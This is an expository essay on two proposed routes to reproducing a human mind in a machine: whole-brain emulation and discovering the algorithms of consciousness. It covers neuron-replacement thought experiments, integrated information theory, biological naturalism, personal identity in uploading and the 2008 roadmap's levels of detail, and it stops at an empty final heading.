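# Two routes to reproducing a human mind in a machine: copying the brain neuron by neuron, or finding the algorithms of consciousness

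## The two routes and what each must produce

Researchers and philosophers have proposed two ways to build a machine that reproduces a particular person's mind. The copying route is to measure the brain's cells and connections, then run an equivalent on a computer or build one in hardware, without first working out how the whole produces a mind. People who work on this route usually call its goal whole-brain emulation, meaning a computer model that reproduces a whole brain's internal cause-and-effect workings at a chosen level of detail. The algorithmic route is to find the procedures by which brains produce conscious experience, implement them directly, and then fit the result to the person. This route draws more on philosophy of mind and the science of consciousness.

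### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It collects input through branching fibres called dendrites. When its voltage passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at contact points called synapses, most of which are chemical. *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity* describes how a spike on the sending side of a chemical synapse triggers the release of neurotransmitter molecules into a narrow gap, and receptors on the far side respond. Synapses also change with use, so they both pass signals along and store what a brain has learned. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* treats this double role as essential to how the network works.

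Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread more widely through tissue and change how readily whole groups of neurons fire or how strongly their synapses act, sometimes for hours.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It leaves out the strength and delay of each synapse and the threshold at which a neuron fires, which this report calls functional parameters. Electron microscopy, the usual way to make such a map, captures little of the molecular information that sets these parameters, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) includes ion concentrations and receptor densities in the state of a brain, and a connectome records neither.

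The human brain has about 86 billion neurons by the usual count, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum at the back of the head and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of its synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, the fruit fly about 140,000 and the mouse about 70 million.

The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, defended the familiar number in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), but recommended using it with caution. The dispute affects how many neurons a human scan must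 cover more than it affects the nature of the task.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that an information-processing system has to be explained at three levels. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* summarises the first two as what problem the system solves and how it solves it; the third is the physical machinery that carries out the solution. According to *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the computational level specifies at least which outputs go with which inputs, the algorithmic level describes the system's representations and the operations on them, and the hardware level describes the molecules, cells and networks that perform those operations.

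*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses list sorting to illustrate the difference. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and merges them. Both turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered one, so they are identical at the computational level, though their algorithms differ. Bubble sort running on two makes of laptop is the same algorithm on different hardware.

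The copying route reproduces the brain's parts on the assumption that its algorithm and behaviour will follow, whether or not anyone can say what the algorithm is. The algorithmic route starts from the algorithm and leaves the choice of hardware open. This could save an enormous amount of work, just as running a sorting program doesn't require a copy of the laptop it was written on. But researchers have to find the algorithm first, and they can't determine which one a brain uses from behaviour alone, just as they can't tell from a sorted list which method sorted it.

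The levels constrain one another. *Computational Psychiatry* points out that some computations would be very laborious for neural tissue, so brains must approximate them. Facts about the hardware can therefore narrow the search for the algorithm, which gives a researcher on the algorithmic route good reason to study neurons even without intending to copy them.

### Consciousness and computation

The algorithmic route is an attempt to write down the basis of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. Campero and colleagues give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. A machine might talk fluently about either without having any such experience, so good behaviour alone does not settle whether it is conscious.

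Whether software could have experiences depends largely on whether computational functionalism is true. This is the view that performing the right computation is enough for a mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave it its modern form in the 1960s. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which is critical of the view, points out that it makes the material irrelevant in principle. Computational functionalism is narrower than functionalism, which ties mental states to a system's functional organisation but leaves open whether that organisation is computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much of the confusion in the literature to people conflating the two.

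Even the narrower thesis has two readings, which Marr's levels separate. The first, which Campero and colleagues associate with Alan Turing, is that having a mind means producing the right outputs for the right inputs. The second, which they attribute to David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini among others, is that how the system gets from input to output also matters. The algorithmic route makes most sense on the second reading, because if matching inputs to outputs were enough, any procedure that did so would work and there would be no special algorithm of consciousness to discover.

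"Performing" a computation also needs a strict definition, because an observer with enough freedom in labelling states can describe almost any physical object as running almost any computation. A theory that accepted such descriptions would imply that minds are everywhere. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that the relevant organisation must belong to the system itself, independently of any observer's labels. On this view, a machine built by either route must physically have the right organisation.

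The algorithm is meant to be general. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) describes a hoped-for computational theory that would cover humans, animals, plants and artificial systems, as Newton's theory of gravity covers the Earth and distant planets. Such a theory would describe what conscious systems have in common, so it would leave out what distinguishes one person from another.

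### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the founding document of the copying route. This technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute grew out of a 2007 workshop, and researchers in the field call it the roadmap. The report distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also matches the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of description.

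They give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes step by step under inputs I, and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f is the rule that turns one state into the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into an output. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, all within some tolerance. It also emulates the first if F is the same rule as f after a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes a model that gives the right outputs only through a clever choice of G.

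Brains do not fit this definition neatly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. A good copy would then behave as the original might have, but it couldn't be expected to predict a person's next thought.

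Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

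The border between the two routes is blurry, because every emulation reproduces the brain at some level of detail. A program that ran a brain's own algorithm on very different low-level machinery would meet the formal definition of an emulation, provided the definition was applied to the algorithm's states. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions, and a successful algorithmic route would sit near the least detailed end.

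Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model on seven scales to decide when it deserves the name: the accuracy of its wiring, the share of neurons it includes, the diversity of its cell types, its plasticity (how much its connections can change), the realism of each model neuron, its neuromodulation and its time resolution. The wiring scale runs from random connections to a complete connectome with verified synapses. Four more scales cover what an outside observer could see, including whether the model copes with unfamiliar situations and whether it learns over seconds, days or years.

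The released version of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses these scales to define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that covers approximately all neurons, follows an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguishes cell types, uses at least point neurons (which treat a neuron and all its branches as one unit) and runs at the timescale of spikes. The text dated September 2025 sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 90 per cent of the neurons, while the released version sets it at 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. Even the stricter threshold would allow an emulation of a human brain to omit about four billion neurons.

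This minimum is a low standard for anyone who wants to copy a person. Meeting it does not make a model accurate, as the researchers who proposed it stress. It also does not require plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model could qualify without being able to form lasting memories. That might be acceptable in a study of how flies groom themselves. The survey does not address consciousness or the preservation of personality.

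### Copying without understanding the whole

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people can copy a brain without understanding it. They distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is arranged and how it responds to signals from knowing why it is arranged that way. They argue that an emulation needs only the first kind of knowledge, which consists of a database of all the relevant low-level facts and the local rules that determine how the brain changes from one moment to the next, including how synapses change with experience.

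Their example is rhythmic activity. The brain may bind separate features into one concept through synchronised oscillations that arise from the properties of neurons and their networks. If so, a correct and complete model of the neurons will oscillate too, even if nobody who built it had heard of the theory. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers might know every component and interaction and still have no idea how these produce consciousness or intelligence.

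The argument holds only if the parts are simple enough to model accurately, a practical computer can run the model, and the workings below some level of detail can be summarised without changing what happens above it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if no such level exists, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. They also concede that, in practice, some understanding of brain function is needed to decide which data to collect and to test the result. Later writers disagree about how much is needed.

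### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom divide success into levels. The first are a parts list, a full scan and a database, none of which is yet an emulation. Next comes a model that shows basic brain activity such as deep sleep, then one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, then one whose activity resembles that of a particular brain more than that of any other and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. At the top are three criteria that Sandberg and Bostrom name but choose not to examine: filling the person's social role, having the person's kind of experience, and being a continuation of the person. Most of these levels can be reduced to four standards for comparing the two routes: the right behaviour, the right internal causes, experience, and being this particular person.

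Behaviour is the easiest to test. If the reproduction were perfect, people who know the original well could not tell its answers from the machine's. Proponents of the copying route expect such behaviour to follow from the copied parts. The algorithmic route would need more than an algorithm for conscious experience, because reproducing somebody's mind would also require algorithms for speech, recognising faces and holding a grudge.

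A faithful copy of a brain reproduces its internal causes down to whatever level the makers chose. The algorithmic route keeps only the causes that are essential according to its theory. If the theory is wrong about which causes are essential, the machine may behave well but lack some of them.

For experience, the advantage shifts to the algorithmic route, because a correct theory of consciousness would let its users build experience in deliberately and explain why it was there. The makers of a copy would have no such explanation and would have to argue that the original was conscious and that everything relevant had been carried over. For a copy in software, they would have to assume, as the roadmap does for its conscious-mind criterion, that different physical materials can support the same mental states. If software turns out to be the wrong medium, the copying route can still build a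 physical duplicate. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an exact material duplicate of a brain would appear to meet every criterion on their ladder except, possibly, personal identity. The algorithmic route has no comparable alternative if no computation is sufficient for experience.

To be this person, the machine must meet two separate demands. First, it must resemble the original, with the same memories, habits and skills. A sufficiently detailed scan would carry these over with everything else. The algorithmic route must get them either from records of what the person said and did, which run into the problem of the diary, or from measurements of the person's brain, which bring back part of the work the route was supposed to avoid. Second, the machine must be a continuation of the original, so that the person about to be copied would have reason to care about its future as their own. No scan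 or algorithm can establish that without a further argument about what personal identity consists in.

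## Thought experiments on whether a copied brain would be conscious and the same person

Nobody has copied a person's brain into a different material, so philosophers have used imagined cases to examine whether such a copy could have the same experiences. In the best-known case, artificial neurons replace those of a healthy brain until none of the originals remain.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

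Later writers argue over the version in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). A surgeon replaces a single neuron with a silicon chip that does the same local job. Tiny converters turn the arriving electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes the response, and more converters turn it into the signals the neuron would have sent. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, without converters. The surgeon continues until the whole brain is silicon, still connected to the same body. If glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons, turn out to matter, the surgeon replaces them too.

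Every swap preserves what Chalmers calls functional organisation. A description of this organisation lists the system's components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the system's inputs. It also includes the rules linking those states to the outputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough, and a coarser one might be. His principle of organisational invariance holds that any system with the same organisation at that level of detail, and in the corresponding state, has exactly the same kind of experience as the original.

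He presents this as a claim about the laws of nature, which he thinks rule out an unconscious silicon duplicate even if the idea involves no contradiction. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is also compatible with the possibility that only neurons, glia and the like can realise the organisation that consciousness needs. The principle would then be true but would not apply to any silicon copy.

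### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The fading-qualia argument supposes that a duplicate could lack them and draws out what would follow:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate, which Chalmers names Robot, has no experience at all.
2. A series of small replacements leads from an ordinary person to Robot, and the functional organisation stays the same at every step.
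3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish in a single step or fade gradually.
4. It does not vanish in a single step.
5. If it fades, some being in the middle has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid.
6. A rational being whose mind is working normally can't be that wrong about its own experience.
7. So the supposition is false, and Robot is conscious.

Premise 4 assumes that replacing a single neuron doesn't abruptly change experience. If it could eliminate a whole field of vision, a surgeon could turn that field off and on by swapping the neuron back and forth. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law that includes such a jump.

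For premise 5 he imagines a halfway being called Joe at a basketball game. Joe's experience of the red and yellow uniforms has faded to something like tepid pink, and the roar of the crowd has become a distant rumble. Joe's organisation still matches the original person's, so he exclaims at the bright colours and complains about the noise. He also believes what he says, if beliefs depend on how a system functions.

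The argument depends mostly on premise 6. When people fall asleep, their consciousness fades, but their abilities fade too, and a drowsy person doesn't insist on being wide awake. Some blind patients with brain damage claim they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the duplicate has experiences, they might differ from the original's. For example, it might see blue where the original sees red. The fading argument can't rule this out, because the beings in the middle of that series could be right that their experiences are intense and varied.

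Chalmers therefore divides the replacement into ten equal steps. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must change the experience noticeably while replacing no more than a tenth of the brain. The surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that step and installs it as a backup alongside the neurons it would replace, with a switch that gives control to one or the other. Flipping the switch turns the person's red experience blue, and flipping it again turns it back.

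The organisation is the same in both positions of the switch, so the person never looks startled, mentions the change or loses track of a conversation. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case, because the change is large and sudden and the person is paying full attention. He adds that if physical make-up could alter experience without altering function, everyone's qualia might already be dancing, since the molecules in living neurons change all the time.

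The argument leaves small gaps. It can't rule out differences too slight to notice, or changes at the edge of attention. It also doesn't directly cover a duplicate that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because nobody could splice its circuits into one. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change what red looks like.

### What the arguments support, and how critics resist them

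If the arguments are sound, they support the copying route much more than the algorithmic one, because they imply that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experience. This principle does not cover a program that reaches the same answers through a different organisation. An algorithmic copy would be such a program unless it happened to match the brain's organisation at the required level of detail.

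In John Searle's version of the replacement story, the patient's consciousness shrinks as the chips go in. The patient wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind" but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. This patient knows what is happening but cannot report it, so premise 6 still holds. Chalmers replies that the horrified thoughts have nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before and Searle would hardly attribute the new thoughts to the chips.

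A better objection to the dancing qualia argument is that introspection may be unreliable. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a case in which the signals travelling from the back of the brain to the front stay exactly the same. If colour experience arises at the back and judgements about it at the front, the switch does not affect the signals on which those judgements are based. We would then expect the person not to notice the switch, so the argument no longer leads to an absurd conclusion.

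The fading argument has a similar weakness. It is meant to persuade a sceptic who already doesn't trust Robot's reports of vivid experience. Joe's reports come from the same organisation, half of it now silicon, so this sceptic needs a reason to trust Joe that doesn't apply equally to Robot. The fact that people ordinarily describe their experiences correctly isn't such a reason, because all the evidence for it comes from people whose neurons haven't been replaced with chips.

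Mogensen resists the argument by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the neural activity behind it is holistic. If so, there may be a stretch of the series in which it is indeterminate whether anyone is conscious at all, unlike in Joe's case.

This makes it easier to hold that silicon would be unconscious, though it isn't evidence for that view. According to *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Ned Block objects that organisational invariance presupposes that functional sameness determines how experience feels. Chalmers tries to justify that assumption with two arguments, but they persuade only readers who would trust introspection in a brain unlike any that has existed.

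### Whether an artificial neuron could do the job

The thought experiment also requires a chip that does everything a neuron does. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, doubts that silicon could. Some neurons fire partly to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. Chalmers replies to such doubts that if silicon can't reproduce a neuron's function, a silicon brain isn't a duplicate and so is no counterexample to the principle. His reply doesn't show that a silicon copy is possible.

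Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, try to make the neuron-replacement story more realistic with neuromorphic chips, which imitate nervous tissue using artificial neurons that exchange spikes and artificial synapses that change with use. They imagine a baby whose cortex is degenerating, rather than an adult whose neurons are replaced one by one. Doctors give the baby a soft implant that learns as the baby does. It takes in signals from the limbs, speech muscles, eyes and ears, helps the child move and speak, and comes to include counterparts of the brain areas that handle pain, language and wakefulness. Engineers later combine what many such implants have learned into a complete artificial brain in a robot body. Benitez, Pennartz and Senn argue that if every piece of this brain took part in some patient's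 conscious experience, there is no reason to deny consciousness to the whole.

This deals with part of Seth's worry, because the implant develops its role over time and never has to match a mature neuron. But Chalmers's argument depends on the organisation staying identical at every step, which this approach doesn't guarantee. A child with the implant who reports pain might be feeling it entirely with the living part of the brain. A robot that draws on many patients' implants would not be a copy of any of them.

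### The simulated storm

Searle also objects that a computer model of the weather is not weather and a model of digestion does not digest anything, so there is no reason to think a software model of a brain would have a mind. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) repeats the comparison and gives the standard reply that a simulation of something can be a real instance of it if being that thing depends only on organisation. A calculator's addition is real addition, for example, whereas a storm has to contain water. Searle's comparison therefore assumes that experience is more like a storm than like addition, which is the point in dispute.

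Part of the objection's appeal comes from the word "simulation", which covers several relations that Kanai and Ma (2026) distinguish in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. In an external simulation, an observer reads a machine's states as standing for something else, as a meteorologist reads numbers as air pressure. A machine implements a computation if its physical states go through the right transitions for all relevant inputs, not just on one recorded run. It intrinsically realises the computation if those states are also causal divisions in the machine itself, rather than groupings an observer chose. A duplicate also shares the original's physical constitution.

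Kanai and Ma argue that if experience depends only on a system's internal causal and computational organisation, any machine that intrinsically realises that organisation has the experience, whatever people call it. They do not claim that any existing computer does so. They also do not think matching inputs and outputs would be enough, because a giant lookup table could do that. They conclude that anyone who denies that a simulated mind is conscious must say which structure the simulation lacks.

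### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), which starts from five features that its proponents find in every experience: it exists for its subject, is specific, is unified, has definite borders and has an internal structure. According to the theory, the physical basis of an experience must have five matching features, defined in terms of the power of a system's parts to affect one another.

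*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate φs for a set of units that can each be on or off. The first step is to put the units into every possible state and record how likely each next state is. The second is to find the cut through the set that makes the least difference to the causes and effects the set has within itself. φs is the size of that difference. If some cut makes no difference, φs is zero, and under the theory the set is not one thing.

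A set with a higher φs than its overlapping rivals is called a complex, and the theory assigns experience only to complexes. The amount of experience, Φ, comes from adding up the irreducible causal roles of the complex's subsets and the relations among those roles:

Φ = Σφd + Σφr

Here φd measures each role and φr measures each relation. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons but seems inessential to consciousness, which the theory attributes to its circuits working largely as separate modules.

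*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a computer small enough to analyse. The computer has 117 on-off units and simulates a system of four, P, Q, R and S. Some of the computer's units hold the current state of the simulation, others hold the rules of the four-unit system, a selector combines the two to find the next state, and a clock controls when the state changes. The computer needs eight updates for every step of the original system, but it reproduces that system's sequence of states indefinitely.

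The four units of the simulated system form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers had the computer simulate a different four-unit system, the computer's causal structure stayed much the same, even though the two simulated systems had very different structures. Grouping the computer's units into larger ones did not recover the simulated system's structure, and a bigger computer of the same design would not recover it either. The computer's signals pass through bottlenecks that keep its parts from forming a single complex.

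According to IIT, a brain emulation on an ordinary computer would therefore have no experience, however detailed the software. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch compare it to a computer model of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the machine. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example in which three small systems carry out the same function and have the same overall dynamics, but one has a high Φ, one has a lower Φ, and the third divides into two pieces. Each could count as an emulation of the others under Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, so if IIT is right, an emulation that meets this definition would not necessarily have the same experience as the original.

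According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), IIT would treat a physical copy of a brain, built in silicon with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's, as conscious in the same sense as a human being. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic chips would be conscious until someone does the calculation. Replacing a brain neuron for neuron might not be enough, because the theory also requires the larger units of a complex to have integrated causal power of their own. A brain whose artificial neurons were each a miniature conventional computer might fail that requirement even if each one behaved like the neuron it replaced.

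Chalmers and the defenders of IIT disagree about whether a serial computer would preserve the organisation that matters for consciousness. Chalmers extends his replacement series to a network of tiny people who each do one neuron's work. These people then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does everything. He holds that the experience would remain as long as the marks on paper preserved the causal organisation. IIT implies that the organisation that matters would be lost in the process.

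The 117-unit computer illustrates an implication of IIT, so it counts against software minds only as far as IIT is credible. The one direct experimental contest between IIT and its main rival that *Scientific American* describes ended without a winner. Anyone who accepts IIT must also accept the consequence Chalmers identified. If engineers converted a talking brain into a conventional computer step by step, it would go on describing its experiences after they had ended. The problem is general. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that IIT gives zero Φ to any purely feed-forward system, one whose signals never loop back, even when it is functionally equivalent to a conscious one. Reports and behaviour therefore could not show which of the two systems was conscious.

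### Biological views

Other critics support biological naturalism, which *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines as the view that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. Seth discusses this position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Biological naturalism rules out the silicon brain that IIT might accept, but not a copy made of living neurons.

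Block's version points to the particular machinery of neurons, including how they convert information between electrical and chemical form. One of his arguments, which Mandelbaum (2022) reviews in *Everything and More*, starts from an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. But if a cue after the display indicates one row, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. They seem to have experienced more letters than they could report. Block takes this to refute functional theories such as global workspace theory, according to which a state is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, including speech.

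If people do experience all twelve letters, the experiment counts against defining consciousness as availability for report, but it does not show that consciousness depends on biology. A silicon duplicate would hold the same letters in the same early visual circuits, and nothing in the result suggests that it would not experience them.

Block also appeals to the explanatory gap, which is that no one can yet say how brain activity could be the same thing as a feeling. He argues that functional theories can't explain why this gap exists. Mandelbaum presents the argument but does not see how it helps, because the biological theory faces the same gap.

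Mandelbaum's own argument is more practical. Neuromodulators can silence a whole circuit, and in *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. So a wiring diagram alone leaves out things that matter to a mind. He concludes that defenders of uploading must either accept the biological theory or become "subneural functionalists", who hold that the functions that matter lie below the neuron, perhaps among molecules. On that view, a copy is possible in principle but may require far more detail than anyone could collect.

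This is a strong objection to copying only the connectome. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, who require a copy to capture all the relevant low-level facts and leave the level of detail open. Some critics go further and deny that the brain has a software level to copy.

Mandelbaum also suspects that an upload without feelings would behave differently from the original person. Desire seems to involve feeling a certain way, so such an upload might want nothing and therefore do nothing. On many theories it could not have beliefs either, since a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. This upload would not be a functional duplicate, so it would not contradict Chalmers.

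### Whether the copy would be the same person

A copy could be conscious and still be a different person. In a 2010 essay on the singularity, Chalmers distinguished three ways of uploading a person (moving their mind to a computer). Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to scan it, then runs the resulting copy. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece while the person goes on living. Non-destructive uploading scans the brain and leaves it intact.

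The non-destructive case supports pessimism. If Dave walks out of the scanner and a computer starts running his upload, there are two conscious beings, and it seems obvious that Dave is the one who walked out. The upload is at best his twin. Destroying Dave's brain during the scan would not change the upload, so it is hard to see how it could turn the twin into Dave.

Gradual uploading supports the optimistic view that the person survives. Suppose that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month. He goes home after each operation with the same memories and plans, and no single operation seems to replace him with someone else. If each step preserves him, he survives all hundred. The surgeons could then do the same operations over days or even minutes, which would look much like destructive uploading. This argument and the pessimistic one are both persuasive, but they contradict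 each other about the destructive case. Chalmers leaves the question open, though he regards gradual uploading as the safest choice.

In the dancing-qualia argument, Chalmers limits the switched circuit to about a tenth of the brain, partly so that the subject clearly remains the same person. If the switch replaced half the brain, one might say that it created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one and so no change to notice.

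Duplication poses a further problem for the optimistic view that a person survives uploading. If engineers ran Dave's scan on two computers, both uploads would remember his childhood, but they would be two people, and two people can't both be identical to Dave. An optimist could stipulate that Dave survives only if exactly one upload exists. His survival would then depend on whether somebody in another building had started a second machine, which seems odd.

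Derek Parfit replies in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is not identity but psychological continuity and connectedness, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. These relations can link one person to several future people, whereas identity can link them to only one. If Dave's mind continues in two uploads, neither upload is identical to him, but each preserves what matters in his survival. On this view, the copying route needs an accurate copy with the right causal link to the original, and whether the copy is "really" Dave is no longer important.

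The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are more doubtful. They argue that many leading theories of what a person is give little reason to expect someone to survive uploading. Ordinary objects follow continuous paths through space, but a person whose brain is in a laboratory one moment and whose mind runs on a distant server the next would have to jump between them. Corabi and Schneider doubt that gradual uploading solves the problem, because the person may simply die slowly as the brain is replaced. Replacing neurons in place does at least avoid the jump, so people who think survival requires spatial continuity have more reason to accept that a person could survive with an artificial brain in the original skull than as a file on a server.

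The accuracy of the copy also matters on Parfit's view. Mandelbaum notes that many people think of themselves as essentially calm or energetic, and that a connectome omits the chemistry behind those traits. An upload that had all of someone's memories but lacked their energy would be only partly continuous with them.

### Joining a machine hemisphere to a living one

Thought experiments can show what a person must accept to hold each view, but they cannot establish whether a rational mind could be badly wrong about its own experience, or whether a chip can substitute for a neuron. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed an experiment that would test part of the question on a living subject.

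Watanabe starts with split-brain patients. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. After the operation, each hemisphere responds to the opposite half of the visual field, and Watanabe infers that each can support its own visual experience. In an intact brain, the two halves of the visual field join into one scene. He proposes connecting a machine hemisphere to a living one in the way that the hemispheres of an intact brain are connected. If the subject then saw a single scene spanning both halves of the visual field, the machine would have to be contributing experience.

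The connection must carry no more information than the natural fibres do, because a richer link might let the living hemisphere construct the missing half of the scene by itself. Watanabe also sees this arrangement as a way to upload someone gradually. The person would live with both hemispheres while memories passed to the machine, and would continue in the machine when the living hemisphere died.

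If the subject reported that half the world was missing, that would show that the machine or its connection did not work. A report of a seamless scene would be harder to interpret, because if the machine sends exactly the signals a living hemisphere would have sent, the living half will respond in the same way whether or not the machine experiences anything. Chalmers saw no point in performing his own switch experiment because he already knew he would report no change, though he thought such a report would be hard to dispute. If the machine hemisphere ran on a conventional computer, supporters of IIT would dispute the report and maintain that the machine half saw nothing, even though they could predict every word the subject said.

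## Arguments about how much detail can be left out

Nobody could measure or compute everything that happens in a brain, so both routes depend on a level of description that ignores most of the physics and keeps what matters. Someone copying a brain needs that level to know what to measure. For example, if synapse strengths are enough, a scan can skip the positions of individual proteins. Someone looking for the brain's algorithm needs it because there would be no algorithm to find if the path of every molecule affected what a person thought next.

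Both routes rely on a property that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Processes that differ enough in size, speed or energy can be nearly independent, so a model can predict the large ones without following the small ones. A computer's logic operations are separate in this way from the electric currents that carry them out. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting the large-scale flow means simulating the small-scale flow too. Small disturbances can also grow in brains, where stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This is a reason not to average over neurons, but it doesn't show whether a model needs to include anything smaller than a neuron.

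### The roadmap's ladder of levels

The 2008 roadmap sorts possible models into eleven levels, adapted from a scheme John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 onward, each level keeps what the previous one contained and adds more.

| Level | What the model contains | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
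| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | Spikes and changing synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
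| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins are joined together | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063–2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

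The figures are for running a human brain at normal speed. The years show when $1 million would buy enough processing power if computing kept getting cheaper at past rates. The earlier year is based on the trend for supercomputers, and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom present all of these as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their processing figure for level 4 looks ten times too low, because the quantities they list for it (10^15 connections, ten operations per connection and 1,000 time steps a second) multiply to 10^19.

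In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected a level from 4 to 6 to be enough. Two were more hopeful about higher-level models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, even if later ones could manage with level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and internal chemistry would probably take level 6 or below. A poll of people invited to discuss emulation is weak evidence, and the range they favoured is very wide, since level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4 by the roadmap's figures.

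Simulating the brain in finer detail takes more computing but less understanding of what the brain is doing, since scientists know far more about the mechanics of molecules than about the functions of brain regions. Sandberg and Bostrom give no computing estimate for level 1, the level closest to an algorithmic account of the mind. It is hard to see how they could, because nobody can work out how much computing a program needs without knowing what the program is.

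### McLean's case against a software level

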